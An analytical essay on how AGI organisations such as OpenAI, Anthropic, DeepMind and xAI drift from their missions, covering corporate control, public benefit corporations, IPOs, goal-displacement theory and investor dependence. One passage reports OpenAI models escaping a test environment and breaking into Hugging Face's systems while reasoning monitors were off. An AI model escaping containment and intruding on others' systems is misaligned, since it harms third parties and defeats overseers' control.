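# How mission-driven organisations building artificial general intelligence change as they grow

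## The organisations, their missions and who controls a company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. An AGI organisation is one whose declared aim is to build it. Four of the most prominent are DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each has stated a mission, a public purpose separate from its business goals, usually in its founding or legal documents. Each is now a large business or part of one.

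There is no agreed test for AGI, and definitions differ. OpenAI (2015), announcing its founding, imagined AI that would "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". Its 2018 charter instead described "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes paid work the measure. Whoever controlled a system that met either definition would have something of enormous commercial value, which is why people worry about ordinary companies controlling one.

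In its 2015 announcement, OpenAI argued that human-level AI could do society a great deal of good, or comparable damage if people built or used it badly. Nobody could predict when it would come within reach, but when it did, it would be important for a leading research institution to be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. A company that has to earn a return for its owners is poorly placed to do so, because the two aims may conflict and the owners have the stronger claim. OpenAI would therefore be a nonprofit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring, puts the founders' view more bluntly, saying they expected harm to the public if a commercial entity with a profit motive developed AGI. The signatories were arguing a legal case and had reason to put it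 strongly, but the announcement broadly supports their account.

The argument overlooks that an organisation without shareholders can still have interests of its own. Its staff want careers and prestige, and they may badly want to be first. The argument also doesn't settle who pays. OpenAI's first backers committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years, an estimate that looks very odd now. Still, the basic idea spread well beyond OpenAI. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares corporate structures at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that the leading AI companies all start from the thesis that AI matters too much to society to leave to purely corporate incentives.

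### Four AGI organisations

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 as an ordinary venture-backed private company. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Lévesque takes this wording from the company's website, but takes Anthropic's mission from its certificate of incorporation. The difference matters because a company can rewrite a web page whenever it likes. Legally, Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a conventional for-profit corporation.

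OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever directed the research and Greg Brockman was chief technology officer. The other seven founding members were researchers and engineers. Its mission, reworded since 2015, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. That arrangement ended in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the subsidiary's replacement, a public benefit corporation (explained below) named OpenAI Group.

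Seven people, most of them from OpenAI's staff, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of its directors. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026.

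xAI has the most tangled record of the four. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, set it up in 2023 with the professed aim of understanding the universe. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI registered in Nevada in March 2023 as a standard for-profit company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit form, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". It dropped that status in May 2024. Yet xAI went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, whose first day of trading Popa (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger talk turns serious after the IPO*, reported in June 2026.

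### How control of a company works

Shareholders provide a company's capital and vote on a few matters, most importantly who sits on the board of directors. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as a sale of the company. The chief executive runs nearly everything else. Whoever picks the directors therefore indirectly picks the chief executive, which is why disputes about AGI organisations keep returning to board appointments.

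In a typical start-up, investors gain a large say in who sits on the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual bargain. Venture capital firms take a considerable risk and in exchange ask for board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra privileges. They often come to hold most of the votes, which lets them steer the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and the eventual sale of the business. The founder may end up with very little. At the software company NetScaler, one of the paper's cases, a single venture firm came to own 60% and the founder 3%. An AGI organisation that followed the standard path would therefore let people who invested for a financial return choose its directors.

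Control of a company need not follow economic ownership, because a share's claim on profits and sale value can be legally separated from its vote. When the October 2025 restructuring closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group's equity, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. But only the Foundation holds the special voting rights that allow it to appoint every member of the company's board. OpenAI says the Foundation can also replace directors at any time. The *November update* from the campaign Not For Private Gain reads the same terms slightly more narrowly, as a sole right to hire directors and a *non-exclusive* right to fire them.

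Companies more often separate money from votes by issuing several share classes with different rights. Founders commonly keep a class that carries many votes per share and sell the public a class with one vote or none. At Anthropic, the co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no claim on profits. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*, puts Musk's share of SpaceX votes at 84%.

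Arrangements of this kind used to be a minority taste. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter: 41% of all companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have campaigned against the practice for years. They buy the shares anyway, and on Ritter's numbers they have not done badly, since technology companies with two classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. (That may only mean that the most sought-after companies can dictate terms.)

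Once elected, directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest instead of their own. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. Courts give directors wide latitude in day-to-day decisions, so the duty matters most when the whole company is up for sale. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 as the example. The offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in his view, refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. This may be too strong, since a Delaware court in 2011 let the board of Airgas, an industrial gas supplier, hold out against a bid well above the market price. But directors are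 still under pressure to accept a high offer, and any who resist have to explain why in terms of the shareholders' interest.

### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose legal forms that change what duties directors have and to whom. A nonprofit has no owners who can take its surplus, and its directors must use its assets for the purpose in its founding documents. In return, a charitable nonprofit in the United States pays little or no tax. The attorney general of its state can take it to court if it strays from that purpose.

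A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. It may pay all of its profits to shareholders.

When OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it told investors and staff in the operating agreement that the duty to the mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) compares that clause with Delaware's rule for PBCs, under which directors balance the three interests with no fixed ranking. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, told Frazier that the company had until then had an enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profits, and would by default lose it as a PBC. Hedley spoke in May 2025, five months before OpenAI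 settled the final terms, which kept more of the old protection than Hedley had feared. Under those terms, the nonprofit can approve or refuse safety and security decisions and can halt the release of a model, according to the *November update* from the same campaign.

For a company that began as a conventional one, the PBC form is a step in the other direction. In the Twitter case, it would have given the directors lawful grounds to consider more than the price. It allows directors to put the public first in a given decision but doesn't require them to, and an outsider will find it hard to show that they struck the wrong balance. Unlike profit, the long-term benefit of humanity has no accounting standards. Ortutay reports that, according to experts who read Anthropic's filing, the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society at all.

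### What a stock market listing changes

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and anyone can then trade them on an exchange. Google DeepMind's parent has been publicly traded since 2004, and SpaceX and Anthropic went public in 2026. OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027. Kitson (2026) reported this in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, based on a conference appearance by Brockman, now OpenAI's president.

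Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its public sale of shares (Anthropic, 2026). It raised roughly another $26 billion by selling shares at the same price to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. The total is more than a hundred times what OpenAI's first donors had pledged eleven years earlier. The seven companies' shares came without ordinary voting rights, so formally they have a claim on Anthropic's future earnings but no say in its direction.

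A listed company must also publish its accounts and disclose its main risks, and its share price reflects what investors think of its prospects. Gadinis thinks this openness could discipline Anthropic as much as its special legal arrangements do, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. Outsiders who dislike a listed company's management can normally buy enough votes to replace the board. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot do this, because the founders' single share outvotes all of theirs together. Nasdaq calls such a business a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules on independent directors. The share price can still put pressure on management, because it affects employees who hold stock and the terms on which the company can raise more money.

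There is little precedent. The PBCs already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its prospectus in 2004, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

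Lévesque thinks it is already clear that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal form, settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. That is a sweeping claim about organisations that differ considerably in who appoints their directors and what duties those directors have, and outsiders seldom see the decisions in which the two aims conflicted. Can founders and a stated mission keep such an organisation to its original purpose as it grows? When they fail, what makes it come to resemble other large firms: investors, competition, the habits of people hired from elsewhere, or the founders themselves?

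## What counts as mission drift

Mission drift is a lasting shift of an organisation's actual priorities away from its mission that the mission itself does not justify, so a single bad decision or a new slogan does not count. An organisation's actual priorities show in where it puts its money, staff and attention, especially when it can't serve both the mission and another aim. If Lévesque is right that AI companies settle conflicts in favour of money, and if they once did otherwise, they have undergone mission drift.

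Most disputes are about the last part of the definition, because any organisation that survives for ten years will have changed a good deal. In 2015, for example, OpenAI promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world, but it now keeps the workings of its strongest models secret. On an early mission page, it had said that it would not keep information private for private benefit, but that it expected to keep some technologies private when there were safety concerns. If OpenAI is secretive because publication would help people do serious harm, the change is a justified adaptation, a new means to the same end, but it is drift if the reason is that a published model is hard to sell. Outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart, and OpenAI may well have both.

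An organisation can also fail at its mission while trying hard to achieve it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of OpenAI's conduct since the restructuring, notes that the company's monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on those evaluations. The episode would be evidence of drift if OpenAI habitually skipped such precautions to save time or money, which outsiders can suspect but have not shown.

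Finally, the mission may never have been sincere. An organisation that adopted a public purpose only to attract donors and recruits has no real mission to drift from. Founders who fear drift can write safeguards that bind their successors, but safeguards are less likely to constrain insincere founders, because those founders write them.

### Three tests

Outsiders cannot observe motives, but they can ask three questions that bear on them.

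One test for mission drift is whether the organisation makes sacrifices for its mission, such as delaying a product, turning away a customer or giving up a source of capital. A sacrifice counts only if a purely commercial firm would have avoided it, since ordinary companies also postpone products that might get them sued. Outsiders see few of these decisions, mostly the ones the organisation wants to advertise.

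One test of mission drift is whether the organisation's founding documents would have allowed the change. The test should use the earliest version, because an organisation that can amend its purpose can always comply with the current text. Failing the test is fairly strong evidence of drift, but passing it is weak evidence of good faith, because a vague document permits almost anything.

When the people who approve a change profit from it, or need money from those who do, their claim that the mission required it deserves closer scrutiny. Their financial interest isn't enough to reject the claim, because a change can serve the mission and also make insiders rich.

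### Goal displacement

Organisations can drift without anyone deciding to abandon the mission. One way this happens is goal displacement, in which a means, such as growth or survival, becomes the end an organisation serves. Sociologists developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century by studying political parties and government offices.

Robert Michels, a German sociologist who had been active in the socialist movement, based much of *Political Parties* (1911) on the German Social Democratic Party. The party campaigned for democracy, yet a small group of officials ran it. Michels argued that a mass party cannot decide everything in assemblies, so it employs full-time officials. They come to control the party's funds and newspapers and develop expertise that ordinary members lack, and most members are happy to leave the work to them. Their income and standing then depend on the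 party's survival, so they avoid anything that might provoke the state into suppressing it. They end up working to preserve the party instead of working for revolution.

Michels called the rise of such leaders an "iron law of oligarchy", a much stronger claim than his evidence supported. His book does not properly compare these cases with organisations whose leaders stayed under control. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman later described one such organisation in *Union Democracy* (1956), the American printers' union, whose members regularly voted out one internal party in favour of the other. Michels's reasoning also has a gap, because leaders whom nobody can remove might still pursue the original aim faithfully, as supporters of founder control hope they will.

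Robert Merton's essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940) describes how officials come to value rules for their own sake. An organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains and rewards them for following rules, and after a while they apply the rules even where doing so defeats the purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. The US authorities refused Balchen citizenship because he had been in Antarctica on an American expedition and so lacked five years' continuous residence. The essay contains illustrations of this kind but no systematic data, so it doesn't show how often the process occurs. In an AGI organisation, a safety team might complete every required test without asking whether the tests still detect the danger.

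Philip Selznick had much better evidence, from fieldwork inside the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in the early 1940s. Congress had created this federal agency in 1933 to dam the Tennessee River, generate electricity and develop a poor region, and it had powerful opponents. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick traced how it won local support by handing its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose allies were the better-off farmers. He called this co-optation, bringing outsiders into policymaking to head off a threat. As a result, the agency sided with its new allies against other federal programmes, including one for poor farmers, and retreated from its policy of keeping a protective belt of land around its reservoirs in public hands.

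But Selznick studied only one agency, and mainly its agricultural work. Local support may have allowed the TVA to keep building dams and selling cheap power. If so, the agency gave up a lesser aim to save a greater one, and the bargain would be a justified adaptation. Selznick could not show what would have happened if the TVA had refused it.

OpenAI's critics describe a similar process in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The statement argues that OpenAI set up its commercial subsidiary only to fund a nonprofit's governance of AGI, and has since elevated its commercial goals "from means to end". Greg Brockman had drawn this distinction between means and end in a 2019 interview quoted in the statement. He said the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity, and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it.

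### Measured drift in microfinance

The most useful measurements of mission drift come from microfinance, which lends small sums to poor people whom ordinary banks turn away. Many of these lenders started as charities and later became companies, and there are enough of them to compare statistically.

The most notorious case is Compartamos, a Mexican lender that began as a nonprofit in 1990, became a for-profit finance company in 2000 and obtained a banking licence in 2006. In April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of the shares on the stock market for roughly $450 million. Compartamos issued no new shares, so the existing owners received all the money and the bank got none to lend. Richard Rosenberg, who analysed the sale for the microfinance research group CGAP, calculated that the original investment had grown by about 100% a year for eight years. Borrowers were paying more than 80% a year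 in interest, before tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, saw this as a betrayal, because microlenders were turning into the moneylenders they were supposed to replace.

Compartamos therefore looks bad on the question of who gains. But nonprofit and public development bodies owned about two thirds of the shares before the sale, so much of the gain went to organisations that could spend it on development. The bank had also grown from about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 to more than 600,000 by the end of 2006, which its defenders attributed to the profit motive. Manuela Angelucci, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2015) later tested the effects of the loans by randomly assigning 238 areas to receive Compartamos lending or go without as the bank expanded into part of the state of Sonora. The loans carried interest rates of around 110% a year. The researchers found modest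 benefits on average and little sign of harm, but the loans did not transform borrowers' lives.

Studies of the wider sector have mostly used average loan size to test for drift. Very poor people borrow very little, and a tiny loan costs almost as much to administer as a larger one. A lender that starts to care more about profit therefore tends to move towards bigger loans and better-off customers. Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch (2007) looked at 124 lenders in 49 countries and found some support for this. Among those that lent to individuals instead of groups, the larger lenders made bigger loans and reached fewer women.

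Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm reached a more reassuring result in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using rating agencies' reports on 379 lenders in 74 countries over eleven years. Average loan size had not risen across the sector, and lenders had not moved towards individual loans or urban customers. Lenders with higher average profits did tend to make larger loans, as the drift hypothesis predicts, but so did lenders with higher average costs. The pull of profit seems to be real, and an efficient lender can apparently offset it. (Lenders that submit to a rating may be better run than the rest, which would flatter the result.)

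Average loan size is a questionable measure of mission drift. Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz (2011) pointed out that it also rises when a lender rewards reliable customers with larger loans, or takes on some richer ones to subsidise the poor. It can miss real drift too. Compartamos lent small sums to poor women throughout, so its loan size would not have shown any drift, but critics objected to the price of the loans and to who received the proceeds.

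### OpenAI's mission wording, 2015 to 2025

Nobody has even a flawed number of this kind for AGI organisations, so people study their statements instead. OpenAI's are unusually well documented because, as a tax-exempt nonprofit, it had to describe its mission in an annual return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected the wording from 2016 to 2024 and notes that it carries some legal weight, since the IRS can use it to judge whether a nonprofit still deserves its exemption. The table compares those returns with OpenAI's other main texts.

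| Document | Purpose | Safety wording |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation, 8 December 2015 | Fund AI research, development and distribution; the technology will benefit the public | None |
| Founding announcement, 11 December 2015 | Advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | AI to be spread as broadly "as is possible safely" |
| Tax returns for 2016 to 2020 | Much the same as the announcement | Help the world build "safe AI technology" |
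| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" |
| Restructuring announcement, March 2019 | Same as the Charter | Pursue the mission mainly by trying to build "safe AGI" |
| Tax return for 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Develop and responsibly deploy "safe AI technology" |
| Tax returns for 2022 and 2023 | Same as 2021 | As in 2021, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
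| Tax return for 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | None |
| Company certificate, October 2025 | Same mission as the nonprofit | Directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues |

OpenAI last changed the mission statement in its tax returns in the return for 2024, when it cut the statement to a single sentence. The new version leaves out "safely" and the founding phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", both of which were in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, twenty days after the restructuring closed. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" had gone. By Willison's reconstruction, OpenAI referred to "safe" technology from 2016 onwards but used "safely" only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, so Fortune (2026)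 was wrong to report that the word had been in every earlier filing.

Another "safely" disappeared with far less notice. In its founding announcement, OpenAI originally called for AI to be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on the day the announcement came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. The version now on OpenAI's website has "as possible", without the safety limit.

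An earlier edit is more interesting for the question of goal displacement. Until 2020 OpenAI told the IRS that it wanted to help the world build safe AI. From 2021 its stated mission was to build general-purpose AI itself, so building AI, previously one means of doing good, became part of the purpose. The much-criticised 2024 version reversed this by making the mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which doesn't require OpenAI to build it. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome.

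OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return in its tax filings for years after taking on investors who wanted such a return. This was defensible on paper because OpenAI had told those investors that the mission came first, though it looks hypocritical. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for an investment vehicle, also warned on its front page that the company might never make a profit.

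### Why the wording may prove little

OpenAI had already used almost the same words as the single sentence in the 2024 return in its Charter. Not For Private Gain also quotes them from the nonprofit's articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020, so the 2024 return brought the tax filings into line with the legal text. The form asks only for a brief description of the mission, and further down the same return OpenAI still wrote of AI "that safely benefits humanity". The Delaware Attorney General (2025), who oversees the nonprofit, describes its mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

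OpenAI added "safely" in its return for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT and began its rapid commercial growth. Few people would take the addition as proof that OpenAI had become more careful, so the deletion probably doesn't prove that it had become less careful.

The legal texts moved in the other direction. The original certificate, which OpenAI attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's register of charities, states a modest purpose and does not mention safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company's certificate to oblige directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security, which matters more than an adverb in a tax return.

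Still, the edits probably mean something. OpenAI dropped its claim to be free of financial pressure at about the time it removed the limits on what its investors could earn, which suggests that it noticed the claim and no longer wanted to make it. It has also continued to rewrite its principles. Euronews (2026) compared the version published in April 2026 with the Charter and found that AGI, once the focus of the whole document, had become one part of a wider rollout of AI. These changes in wording are a reason to examine OpenAI's conduct, using the three tests.

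### The tests applied to OpenAI

OpenAI has made some sacrifices for its mission. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety and security committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and that its requests for more data had held up others. He reported no pushback. Delays matter commercially because a model can lose its lead within months, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public has no details of when or why the committee used these powers. The nonprofit spent very little for most of OpenAI's history. In 2024, according to its tax return, it had one employee and gave away $7.6 million. It has since pledged $25 billion, but gave no timetable when it announced the sum.

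The most demanding commitment in OpenAI's Charter is to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In September 2026, critics were still asking what OpenAI had done to prepare for this.

OpenAI's founding documents gave it a lot of discretion. In the 2015 certificate, it undertook to open-source its technology only "when applicable". A nonprofit may also own a business that pays its investors, so the for-profit subsidiary of 2019 was compatible with the text as long as it served the purpose. The 2025 restructuring is harder to reconcile with the certificate, which rules out organising for anyone's private gain and dedicates the nonprofit's property irrevocably to its purposes. That property included a claim on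 all profits above the investors' caps. Whether giving up this claim was legitimate depends largely on whether the nonprofit received fair value for it. California's attorney general agreed not to object partly on the understanding that it had. A jury also rejected Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's change of form (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, May 2026).

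Whether OpenAI's nonprofit gained from the new terms depends on how much value the company eventually produces. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their stake and expected lower multiples for later ones (OpenAI, 2019). If C is the sum of everyone's caps and V is the total value the company eventually produces, the old terms gave the nonprofit whatever was left above the caps, V − C. The new terms give it 26%, or 0.26V. The old terms were therefore better for the nonprofit if V is more than about 1.35 times C. This rough comparison leaves out the nonprofit's small earlier shareholding, any later dilution and a warrant for more shares if their value rises at least tenfold in 15 years.

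The nonprofit therefore gets more under the new terms if OpenAI does moderately well, but investors and staff get more if it does spectacularly well. In 2019, OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe investors and staff. At ten times C, the nonprofit would have received 9C under the old terms but would receive 2.6C under the new ones. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, instead stresses that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Having the money earlier is an advantage if it can do the most good before AGI, but this hardly explains why investors needed the upside afterwards.

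These results are suspicious but not conclusive. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) says the changes follow nearly a decade of "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". The argument behind this, which goes back to the Charter, is that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, that this costs billions, and that investors will supply the money only on terms they like, so accepting their terms serves the mission.

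Each step of the argument is plausible, but it would justify nearly any concession that kept OpenAI ahead, and an organisation that had drifted completely could use it word for word. Not For Private Gain replies that the nonprofit structure was always supposed to bring competitive disadvantages, and that OpenAI being ahead helps humanity only if it is a better leader than its rivals. OpenAI had set only one limit on the argument in advance, which was its promise to stop competing and assist another project.

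### The "smokescreen" charge

Some former employees think "drift" is too mild a word. In April 2025 twelve of them tried to file a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, and one of them, Todor Markov, added a personal declaration. The Decoder quotes Markov's allegation that OpenAI had used the Charter "as a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", while the Charter put no real check on the organisation's growth. The judge declined to accept the brief, on the grounds that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then at issue.

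Markov's main evidence was that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that Altman had denied knowing about them until documents with his signature surfaced. Fortune (2025) reports that Markov concluded Altman was probably also lying about other important matters, including OpenAI's commitment to the Charter. The agreements count heavily against Altman's candour, but they are weak evidence of what the Charter was intended to mean in 2018. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

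There is some evidence of sincerity at the start. In a private email of May 2015, which came out in the lawsuit, Altman proposed an AI project whose technology would belong "to the world via some sort of nonprofit". In the same sentence, he proposed "startup-like compensation" for the people working on it. Altman was trying to interest a rich backer, so the email isn't a reliable record of his private views, but it suggests that the public purpose and the prospect of private reward both predated OpenAI.

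The Charter may have been sincere at first and later become mainly a recruiting tool. It evidently helped with recruiting. According to The Decoder, some of the former employees had reportedly turned down offers from companies such as Google and Anthropic because they trusted the nonprofit's oversight. In a field where a few hundred researchers can command very high salaries, a mission that attracts them is a commercial asset, and publishing one costs very little.

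## How dependence on money and computing power shifts priorities

In Selznick's account, the Tennessee Valley Authority made concessions to people whose support it needed. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built a general theory on such observations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). Their central idea, resource dependence, is that outsiders gain influence over an organisation by supplying what it cannot do without. An AGI organisation depends above all on money and on computing power, or compute, which consists of the specialised chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

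### What makes a supplier powerful

According to Pfeffer and Salancik, a supplier has power over an organisation to the extent that the resource matters to the organisation, the supplier can freely decide who gets it, and the organisation cannot obtain it elsewhere. If one of these conditions is missing, the supplier loses most of its power. An office cannot work without electricity, for example, but the local utility has little power over it because regulators usually oblige the utility to serve everyone at a published price. Dependence can also be mutual, as when a supplier sells most of its output to one customer and so can hardly threaten to stop selling.

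Salancik tested the theory on large American defence contractors at a time when the government was pressing them to hire more women. He wrote to them asking about their programmes, and the companies that relied more on government business tended to answer more fully. This gives the theory some support, but writing a good letter takes little effort. It shows that dependent firms want to look compliant, not necessarily that they change what they do.

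An organisation can try to limit a supplier's power by finding alternatives, building up reserves, signing long contracts or bringing the supplier onto its board. It can also end the dependence by merging with the supplier, but it then loses its own independence. DeepMind's founders did roughly this when they sold the company to Google in 2014. DeepMind gained money and chips on a scale that few start-ups could match, and in 2019 alone Google's parent wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. But DeepMind's leaders had very little bargaining power after the sale. They spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down.

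### The argument from capital

Applied to AGI organisations, the theory gives a simple argument for expecting mission drift:

1. Building AGI takes vast amounts of capital.
2. People who supply capital expect a return on it.
3. People who supply something an organisation cannot do without gain influence over it.
4. That influence moves the organisation's priorities towards their own.

It would follow that an AGI organisation comes to put more weight on financial returns, whatever its founders intended.

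The claim about cost has held up well so far. OpenAI says it received only about $130 million in donations, far less than its backers had pledged, and that it needed billions. However, the cost depends on the organisation's goal. A laboratory that only studied safety, or that stayed a year or two behind the leaders, could manage on much less. Trying to be among the first requires far more capital, so founders who insist on being at the cutting edge are also choosing to depend on investors.

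Some investors back an organisation because they support its mission, but they can later sell their shares to others who may not. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried professed similar concerns. FTX invested $500 million and collapsed in 2022. Its bankruptcy estate, which had to raise as much as it could for creditors, sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer belonged to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. The shares had no votes, so the sale changed little inside Anthropic.

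The largest backers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also supply compute. They can profit if their shares in an AI company gain value and also when the company spends its money on their services. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report on their deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, found that the deals committed the AI companies to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud, and gave the investors various rights of consultation, control or exclusivity.

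Such deals do not all produce the same influence. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, though not control. In November 2024 it had decided that Google had gained no such influence over Anthropic. This is roughly what Pfeffer and Salancik would predict, because OpenAI had long relied on a single cloud company and Anthropic had two. (The authority was applying merger law and had no reason to ask about either company's mission.)

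The claim that this kind of influence changes priorities is the hardest part of the argument to test. The best evidence comes from what happened to OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits.

### OpenAI's capped-profit company

A capped-profit company, as OpenAI used the term from 2019 to 2025, pays investors up to a fixed multiple of their investment and owes any returns beyond that to a nonprofit. OpenAI created one in March 2019 as a limited partnership controlled by its nonprofit. Investors contributed money and employees contributed work in return for a claim on future profits. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

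OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would have earned $3 billion without the cap, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. If it earned $500 million, the investor would keep it all. If OpenAI failed, the investor would lose the $10 million.

The cap was therefore a promise about who would receive an enormous windfall. It did little to reduce commercial pressure in the meantime, because until investors reached the cap, they gained as much from each extra dollar of profit as they would have without it. A hundredfold return is rare even in venture capital, so the first investors gave up profits that few of them could have counted on.

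OpenAI also tried to lower investors' expectations. Its operating agreement advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play once AGI existed. This warning and the clause that ranked the mission above profit made it hard for investors to complain later that OpenAI had misled them. It is less clear whether any of them behaved like donors. Microsoft eventually committed about $13 billion and negotiated for a great deal in return. More fundamentally, the warning protected OpenAI only against people who had already invested, while an organisation that keeps needing capital depends on future investors, who can refuse the old terms.

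### Microsoft and the end of the cap

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying code of GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, and in 2023 it agreed to invest more, reportedly $10 billion. Microsoft's returns were capped, it had no seat on the board, and its licences excluded AGI, with OpenAI's board to decide when AGI had arrived. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power every day, and the contract ruled out other suppliers. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire the staff helped reverse the decision.

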